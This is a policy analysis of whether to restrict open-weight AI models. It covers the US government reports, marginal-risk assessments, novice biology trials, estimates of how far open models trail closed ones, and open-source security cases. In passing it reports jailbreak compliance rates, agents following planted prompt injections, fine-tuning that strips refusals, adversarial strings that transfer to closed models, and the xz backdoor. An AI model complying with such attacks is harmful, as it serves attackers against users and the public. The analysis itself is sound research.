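# Judging Open-Weight AI Models by Marginal Risk and by the Record of Open-Source Software

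## What the two government reports asked and concluded

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. In 2024 two US government bodies considered whether the law should limit the release of such models, and both found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, published its report in July. The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 24 members of Congress, published its own in December.

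The case for that conclusion draws on two kinds of evidence. The first is a comparison of open models with closed models and other existing technology, to find how much extra risk the open models add, which is called marginal risk. The second is the history of open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute.

### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

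A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. The model learns these weights from a huge number of examples during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power has a working copy of the model.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets people use it through an app or an online interface for other software. By mid-2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, among others, had published the weights of some of their models, though not always the most advanced ones. A developer who publishes weights may still hold back the training data and code, so an open-weight model can be much less open than open-source software. Developers can also choose a halfway arrangement, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, widening access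 in stages, or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) lists three consequences of publishing weights. First, users can modify the model, mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. Users can fine-tune a model to handle a language that its developer neglected. They can also train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests and share the altered copy. Users of closed models also find prompts that get round the safeguards, but the developer can screen what they send to the model. That defence does not work reliably once the weights are published.

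Second, the developer can no longer control or see how people use the model. It cannot withdraw the weights or cut off an abusive user. A hosting site can delete its copy of the weights, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Third, the model can run on private machines. A hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to an AI company, but this also means the company cannot spot misuse. Users of the largest models have less privacy because they more often depend on commercial data centres, which can be subject to legal orders.

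### NTIA's question and its answer

The NTIA report came out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. In section 4.6, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to send him recommendations. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, even if the model has safeguards. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

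The order also sets a minimum size of "at least tens of billions of parameters" (a parameter is, for practical purposes, one weight). NTIA treated 10 billion as the cut-off and admitted this was a poor proxy for danger. People were already using much smaller models to produce sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

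NTIA published a request for comment in February 2024, received 332 replies, and held two public events. It based its findings "in large part" on this feedback. The agency chose marginal risk as its standard, in a version with three conditions, to avoid holding open models to stricter rules than equally risky alternatives. People who cite the report often need its added caution that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

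On the gravest risk, weapons of mass destruction, NTIA stated that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people more than the information already on the internet. It expected this could change with models trained on specialized data or with better multi-step reasoning. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It saw phishing and other deception as the most likely near-term problem, and noted that attackers already had capable free tools and might see little reason to switch. NTIA did not try to combine these judgments because it thought models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether open weights did more harm than good overall.

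The agency then weighed three policies.

| Policy | What it could involve | NTIA's case for it | NTIA's case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights | Bans on publication, export controls, licences, compulsory staged release | Keeps dangerous models, such as those trained on biological data, from malicious users and rival states | Slows safety research and other science, may push investment abroad, and achieves little if other countries keep publishing |
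| Monitor and prepare to respond | Audits, testing, research, expert staff | Buys time to learn, and allows narrower measures later | Costs the government a great deal and burdens companies, small ones above all |
| Accept or promote openness | No action, or subsidies and favourable procurement rules | Lightest burden on developers, more access for small firms and academics | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce risks as they appear |

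Some commenters also questioned whether the government could legally restrict the publication of weights, arguing that the First Amendment protects it, as some courts have held for open-source software.

NTIA recommended the middle course, in which the government would leave developers free to publish for now but keep the option of restricting some future classes of model. It found that the evidence in July 2024 was not sufficient to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. People who quote this finding often leave out the second part. The agency's main argument against acting at once was that a ban would cut off the research needed to learn whether a ban was justified.

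The monitoring plan had three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on it. To collect evidence, agencies would encourage audits of leading models, and compel them where the law allowed. They would also fund research and keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators and a threshold. Evidence about closed models mattered as much as evidence about open ones, because what the best closed models can do today is a fair guide to what open models will do in months or years. To evaluate the evidence, officials would track this lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the policymaking runway, and compare the indicators with the thresholds. They could then restrict weights, but only where marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. They could also take measures further downstream, such as controls on laboratory materials or better phishing filters.

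An appendix shows how this might work for a model that helps people build a weapon. Officials would establish how much training a person still needs to succeed with the model's help, from a specialized doctorate down to no special education, and how easily that person can buy the materials. If success takes a doctorate and only licensed sellers supply the materials, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could succeed with legally unrestricted materials from a specialty supplier, it would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could succeed even though the materials are heavily regulated, the only option listed is to restrict the models. NTIA offered this as an illustration and set no actual thresholds.

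NTIA's advice to wait makes most sense if the government also monitors the risks, because a lack of evidence is weak reassurance when nobody is equipped to collect it. NTIA wrote that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It also warned that strong enough evidence to justify a restriction might emerge only after a developer had released the dangerous model, when a restriction would achieve least.

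### The House task force, and what testimony can establish

The House task force, led by California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published its report on December 17, 2024. According to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024), the members met with more than 100 experts and produced over 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations across AI policy. The report covered open models in one short chapter, "Open and Closed Systems".

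In that chapter the task force found that open models encourage innovation and competition, and that there was limited evidence for restricting them. It advised continued monitoring of the risks. This position is close to NTIA's, since both bodies put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and left room to reconsider. NTIA had also linked innovation and competition to the history of open-source software, when it quoted a passage on how that history offers "a vision of the value" to expect from open weights. NTIA advised the president and designed a procedure for federal agencies, while the task force described its work as a blueprint for Congress and said it was "not the final word on AI".

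Both bodies relied heavily on what people told them, NTIA in written comments and the task force in meetings. Such evidence is useful for some purposes. A company can explain what it uses open models for and what a licensing rule would cost it. A biosecurity expert can point out that learning how to design a pathogen is only one of several obstacles to making one. Comments also expose objections that officials would otherwise miss, such as the constitutional one.

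Responses to a government consultation are weak evidence of how large a risk is, because people choose whether to respond and many have a stake in the outcome. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, the online version of the report's background chapter, has a note quoting 17 submissions that support the agency's remark that commenters generally agreed on the marginal-risk approach. They include submissions from Meta, whose open models were then the best known in the United States, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and Databricks, which had released an open model of its own. GitHub wrote that available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions", and Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". The note also quotes groups with no obvious commercial interest, such as Public Knowledge and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so the agreement extended beyond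 the industry. But these groups agreed that officials should measure the difference in risk between open models and the alternatives, not on how large that difference is. Only experiments can settle that, and in 2024 researchers had run few of them, nearly all on models that were already public.

### What became of the advice

The Trump administration revoked the order behind the NTIA report on its first day in office, January 20, 2025, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq. The revocation removed the official definition of a dual-use foundation model and ended the hiring programme that NTIA had counted on for expert staff. It changed nothing for developers of open models, whom NTIA had advised against restricting.

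America's AI Action Plan set out the new administration's position in July 2025. It left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer and called on the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. The plan's reason was geopolitical, which had been one consideration among many for NTIA. Open models could become global standards, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. Its measures included giving startups and academics better access to computing power and having NTIA help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. This was the third policy in NTIA's terms, promotion. The plan also kept part of the second by directing government testers to assess leading models for national security risks and to examine the models of foreign adversaries.

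In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights, alongside American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing.

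The second figure is a good reason for an agency or a company to be careful about using DeepSeek. Neither figure is much help in estimating marginal risk, which is how much more harm someone could do with DeepSeek's weights than without them. A determined attacker can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model by fine-tuning, so a high refusal rate would have offered limited protection.

In 2026, attention in Washington moved to the most capable closed models and what they could do in cyberattacks. President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then voluntarily give the government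 access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention open weights, but its definition doesn't exempt them, so on the text alone an open-weight model with strong enough cyber abilities would qualify. Section 3(c) matters more for open developers. Under it, the section on frontier models authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

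The exemption came with the framework that officials wrote under the order. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models from US companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of American reporting, adds that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump. Outsiders cannot check these details because the White House has kept the framework private. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

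If the reports are right, the arrangement resembles part of NTIA's plan. Officials examine closed models, which indicate what open models will later be able to do, and leave open models alone until something changes. But the arrangement lacks public thresholds, and there is no published account of how a worrying result for a closed model would affect the release of an open model with the same abilities. The test also covers only cyber abilities, whereas NTIA wanted a broad list of risks. A review of open weights is most useful before publication, because the weights can't be withdrawn afterwards.

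Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide until July 1. It could not have done so if it had published the weights. Khawam still sees a role for export controls on open models, but only at particular chokepoints.

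The American response to Chinese open models has so far been narrower than a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article of October 15, describes restrictions on government purchasing, technical defences by American companies against the copying of their models, and efforts to make American open models more competitive. As of that date, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over allegations of such copying. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that face export restrictions.

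Federal support for American open models is less settled than the 2025 plan suggested. In August 2026 the White House published a national security technology strategy with 15 critical areas, including AI, which has 12 subfields. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that neither open weights nor open-source software development appears in the strategy's 24 pages. The omission may mean little, because the strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete and the White House science office still had to produce a separate AI plan.

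The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told NTIA in 2024 that policy options for open models should wait until people understood the marginal risk better. On December 2, 2026, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the same group was pressing Congress to keep the models available, this time citing their benefits across industries, including lower costs.

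## Measuring what open models add to existing risk

The case for restrictions depends on what counts as evidence, and NTIA counted only marginal risk. To qualify, a risk had to exceed the risk from closed models of the same class. It also had to exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Finally, it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from weights that developers had already published.

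Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that writes convincing phishing emails. The model adds no marginal risk if criminals can get equally good emails from a closed chatbot, templates on the web, or last year's open model. NTIA included the comparison with older open models because a ban can only affect models that are still unpublished. That comparison matters less for other policies, such as email filtering, which has to stop all phishing regardless of which model wrote it.

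### Six steps for assessing a misuse

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a fuller method a few months before NTIA reported, and NTIA quoted its definition of marginal risk. Its 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Meta. The paper adapts its six steps from the way security engineers analyse threats, and one of its worked examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

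| Step | Their answer for automated flaw-finding, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws they can exploit |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need one flaw where defenders must cover them all |
| Describe the defences without open models | Layers of protection, scanning one's own software first, and rewards for people who report flaws |
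| Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of successful malicious use; developers of closed models would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
| Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and stronger models do not upset the balance between attack and defence |

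Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this area was low. That conclusion depends on the assumptions in the last row, which seemed more reliable in 2024 than they do now.

They also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had skipped some of the steps or covered them only in part. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, without calling them wrong. An incomplete study is equally poor evidence that the risk is small. The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

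### NTIA's verdicts in 2024

NTIA's firmest conclusion was that no existing model gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did, but its support for this was weaker than the wording suggests. Shortly before, NTIA had called the comparison between open models and search engines "unclear", and in a note to the finding it named a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure tool AlphaFold. Kapoor and colleagues did cite some experimental support, two studies from early 2024 in which language models had not significantly improved people's access to the information needed for a biological attack.

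NTIA reached no overall conclusion about cyberattacks because it expected the added risk to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill.

NTIA did find an increase in one harm, sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. Open models had made it cheap to produce enough realistic images to overwhelm the police and the staff of online platforms. NTIA judged this worse than what closed models or older tools allowed. But most of the models responsible fell below the agency's cut-off for dual-use foundation models, 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's examples, has 860 million, so a ban on publishing dual-use foundation models would not have covered it.

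Kapoor and colleagues also found considerable marginal risk in sexual images of adults. Many of the models run on a laptop or a phone, so the researchers thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading. They favoured action against the images and against models that people had adapted specifically to make them.

### Trials with novices in biology

NTIA had no large laboratory trial to draw on when it judged biological risk. The research organisation Active Site ran one a year later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly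 assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that AI could have made success anywhere from a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. The researchers therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

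The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because the plausible range of effects includes a doubling of the success rate. All the models were closed, but without their filters they were a fair stand-in for open models of the same ability. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

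*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done at a computer. Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a scientific or technical background worked on longer programming tasks. The questions and tasks came from eight benchmarks, several of them about viruses and other pathogens. Such a study can measure whether AI helps novices reach correct answers. Nearly all of Active Site's participants failed to complete the laboratory work, even though they had access to models that outscore experts on some biology tests.

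### OpenAI's comparison before a release

Neither trial compared an open model with its rivals, but OpenAI did so in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written by OpenAI staff, reports the comparison. OpenAI tested the model as it stood and a version it had made as capable as it could in biology and hacking, since a determined attacker might do the same. The rivals were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

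In biology, the strengthened version scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led by one point on that test. It generally beat the other open models, though often by little. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and every model scored zero on attacks against simulated networks unless the testers gave hints. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI released the model.

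This is close to what NTIA's definition requires, because it was done before release and covered closed models as well as open ones. The comparison with o3 also tested absolute danger. OpenAI had rated o3 below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, so a weaker model should be below that level too.

However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and benchmark scores measure harm only indirectly. The researchers strengthened gpt-oss but not the rival open models. As they point out, this understates what the rivals could do, so the study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

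### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2024 NTIA had only commenters' estimates of the policymaking runway, meaning how long open models lag behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta thought a general estimate was impossible.

Several groups now measure what open models can do. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability and collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

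| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months, going by release dates |
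| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | About 4 months, going by release dates |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for earlier models |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6–7 months |

All these figures are well below a year and a half. The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to treat the shortest ones with caution. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

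The lag also doesn't measure price. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, open models are much cheaper to run than the older closed models they match. An attacker who needs many attempts may care more about price than about a few months' difference in ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of the runway

Because Claude Mythos Preview is skilled at hacking, Anthropic released the closed model in April 2026 only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. AISI counts it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. This was the kind of early warning NTIA had in mind. If open models kept trailing closed ones by AISI's figure of four to seven months, they would be as capable between August and November.

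In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, by then the best open model for cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind closed models. That lag would put it level with the closed models of March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. The estimate does not establish that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, because a lag averaged over ordinary progress poorly predicts how quickly others can copy an exceptional jump.

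Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 could exploit the interval between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its delivery to users. In a researchers' test, the model turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that need a single click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This result weakens the assumption of Kapoor and colleagues that stronger models would leave the balance between attack and defence much as it was.

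Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

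The runway worked reasonably well as a forecast, since a closed model gave several months' notice of a serious problem. The notice was most useful for repairing software, which helps against any attacker. It would have been less useful for restricting weights, because the strongest open model came from a Chinese company that an American ban on publication would not have reached. The forecast also works only if the leading closed developers reveal what their models can do. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, officials would have had less time.

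### A baseline that rises with each release

One objection to judging models by marginal risk is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a harmful task and that 1 percent of them succeed using the internet alone. A regulator approves any open model that raises the success rate by less than 1 percentage point over the best model already available. Developers publish ten models in turn, and each adds 0.9 points. The regulator approves all ten, and the success rate rises to 10 percent, so 100 people succeed each year instead of 10.

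A regulator who always measured from the original 1 percent, and allowed a total rise of 5 points, would approve five models and refuse the sixth. This limits the total, but refusing the sixth model achieves little if a foreign developer publishes one just as capable. A regulator needs the marginal figure to estimate what banning a particular model would achieve, and the total to decide how much to spend on defences or whether to seek an international agreement.

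Wallace and colleagues share the worry and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small advances could add up to a dangerous level. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and those companies can now compare their next models with gpt-oss.

NTIA rightly cautions that equally unsafe rivals do not justify releasing a model, but the three comparisons do not reflect this. Under these comparisons, a model exactly as dangerous as an existing open one has no marginal risk.

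The grid in NTIA's appendix handles the problem better because its indicators are levels rather than increases. For a weapon whose materials are sold only by licensed sellers to licensed buyers, the grid's entry is to do nothing as long as making the weapon with a model's help still takes a specialized master's degree. If tests indicate that a hobbyist or someone with a specialized bachelor's degree could make it, the only option listed is to restrict both open weights and access to closed models for that class of model, whether one release or ten caused the change.

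Officials would still have to decide how often a person must succeed to count as able to do a task. They would also need a comparison group like the one in Active Site's trial. Without that group, they might have credited AI with the four successes among the people who used it.

### Evidence that comes after release

The other objection is that proof of a model's danger may come only after its release, as NTIA itself warned. The agency responded by treating tests of the leading closed models as an early warning.

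The biology trial shows how little time that can leave. It began on June 26, 2025, and the results came out almost eight months later, on February 18, 2026. Three weeks before publication, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. o3, one of the strongest closed models available when the trial began, scores 147. If the trial had found a large effect, an open model of similar general ability would already have been public.

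Tests without human participants are much faster, and OpenAI completed its comparison before it released gpt-oss. NTIA recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their weights become public and publish the results as far as possible. The June 2026 executive order did not require this, so American developers of open models can still decide whether to test.

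## Open-source software's security record and how far it applies

Defenders of open weights also appeal to the history of open-source software, arguing that published code is safer because more people check it, find its flaws sooner and fix them. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A critic named Levy answered that the code may be available and asked, "But is anyone reading it?"

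Openness may help more with fixing flaws than with finding them. O'Reilly's book chapter *Open Source and Security* argues that Raymond's claim is wrong about finding security flaws but right about fixing them. Once someone has found a flaw, many people can make the repair quick and easy.

### Comparing open and closed software

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared 17 widely used programs, eight open-source and nine closed-source, including rival browsers, office suites, databases and operating systems. Schryen took their known security flaws from the US government's register as it stood in January 2009, then checked whether each flaw had a patch.

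| Measure (median program) | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws still without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |
| Flaws rated highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Severity score, out of 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

All three figures favour open source, but neither difference in severity was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for the share of severe flaws and 0.11 for the score). With only 17 programs, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, so the study doesn't establish that the two kinds of software are equally safe. The clearest pattern was variation among vendors, and even among one company's products. Microsoft had left 4 percent of the published flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, compared with about two thirds of those in its browser and email program. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy mattered more than whether it published its code.

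Simple counts of flaws are a poor guide to security. Firefox 2, an open-source browser, had 167 published flaws, while Internet Explorer 7, released six days earlier, had 74. Firefox may have been less secure, or more people may have been looking for its flaws. If scrutiny works as its supporters say, it should raise the count at first. A count also leaves out flaws that nobody has reported, and some of those last a long time even in public code. Schryen cites a study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, in which the typical flaw present from the outset survived for at least 2.6 years.

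The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a similar view in its July 2026 guide for federal agencies. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, the agency calls open-source software "no more or less risky than other software". CISA says the advantage of open-source software is that agencies can check the code themselves rather than rely on a vendor's assurances.

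### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature that lets one computer test whether another is still connected by sending it a short message to echo. The sender states how long the message is, and OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of other data from the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

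The Heartbleed flaw was in public code for two years before Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014. A Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, found it independently within two weeks. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that it had exposed 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular. They found no sign that anyone had exploited it before the announcement, but attacks began within a day.

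The Log4Shell flaw lasted longer, for more than eight years. It was in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs use to keep a record of events. In July 2013, Log4j's volunteer developers accepted an outsider's contribution that let it fetch data from other computers. As a result, anyone who could get a chosen line of text into the record could make the server download and run their code. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the problem in November 2021, by which time it potentially affected hundreds of millions of devices.

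The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a federal inquiry, concluded that an experienced reviewer could have caught the flaw in 2013. The volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. The inquiry also describes a drawback of working in public. The developers began discussing the repair openly on November 29, and a Chinese security firm posted evidence of a working attack on December 9, a day before the official fix. The Board thought the firm might have worked out the attack from a trial version of the fix, but could not confirm this. GLM-5.3's success in turning Firefox fixes into attacks suggests that AI will make this problem worse.

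An attacker sabotaged XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The attacker spent years earning the maintainer's trust, amid what *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes as a pressure campaign, and became a maintainer too. In January 2024, the attacker added the first part of a backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight malicious changes among many ordinary ones. The backdoor could give its owner full control of an affected machine, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that it received the maximum severity score of 10.

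Andres Freund, a developer who was not a security researcher, found a backdoor in xz/liblzma after noticing that remote logins were using too much computing power. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund (2024) announced the discovery on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, about five weeks after the first infected release and before most users had received it. The attacker had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like compressed test data. The instruction that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so a volunteer who read only the public source code would have missed it.

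Three famous failures are too few to show how often open code fails. Closed software has failed too, as in the attack that reached several organizations through SolarWinds, a commercial product. The three open-source cases do refute the strong version of Raymond's claim, since millions of people relied on OpenSSL and Log4j for years without anyone spotting the flaws. But they support a weaker version, because in each case someone outside the project found the problem without needing permission to look.

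### From code to models

NTIA expected open weights to bring similar benefits. More people could examine a model, find its weaknesses and add safeguards suited to a particular use, such as filters for a therapy chatbot. Academics and non-profits could do safety research without building their own model. Llama 2, for example, enabled outside research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's judgments of their answers. Independent auditors could check a developer's safety claims, and security teams could adapt a model to detect attacks.

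NTIA qualified several of these points. Auditors need model weights for most useful tests, but a thorough test requires more than the weights. Many developers also do their most effective cyber defence work internally.

CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, a 2024 post about the agency's submission to NTIA, makes the historical argument most explicitly. It notes that open-source software faced a similar debate in the 1990s, and argues that public study can help secure open models as it has helped secure software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* also cites practices that made open-source software more secure, such as shared tools. The comparison works best for the ordinary software around a model. For example, PyTorch, which developers use to train both open and closed models, is open-source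 code that programmers can read and patch like any other.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that publishing code has done far more good than harm for most software and has helped defenders more than attackers. They doubt that these benefits carry over to the most capable models, where they expect the advantage to shift towards attackers, because models differ from code in how people inspect, repair and misuse them.

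### Whether outsiders can inspect weights

A programmer who reads the relevant part of OpenSSL can see that it never compares the claimed length of a message with the real one. A model's weights contain no readable instructions, and nothing in them labels a harmful ability. Researchers have to look for one by experiment, for example by trying many inputs or measuring activity inside the model. Seger and colleagues argue that this takes much more time and money than looking for flaws in software.

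The xz attacker exploited the same weakness on a small scale by hiding code in files that people don't read. Government participants at the *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* said that users of closed software must trust the vendor, while users of open-source software can trust the code and the process behind it. Open weights alone do not offer that second kind of trust. CISA's 2026 guide accordingly tells agencies to treat an "open source" AI system as proprietary software if they cannot see how its developer trained it, as reported in Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026).

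Supporters of outside scrutiny reply that researchers need the weights precisely because models are so hard to understand. Seger and colleagues describe one success, in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. As supporters would predict, outsiders had found a weakness in closed products by studying open ones. Seger and colleagues also count the method as a risk because attackers could use it too.

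They would prefer developers to give vetted researchers and auditors special access. That could preserve much of the benefit for planned research, but the developer would still decide who gets access. Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating slow logins, and no one would have chosen him in advance to audit xz.

### Repairing a bug and repairing a model

The OpenSSL developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a check that discards any message whose claimed length exceeds its real length. They released the fix on April 7, 2014, the day they announced the flaw. Within 24 hours, only five of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable. Almost two months later, 3 percent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. When Durumeric and colleagues contacted the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, patching rose by 47 percent.

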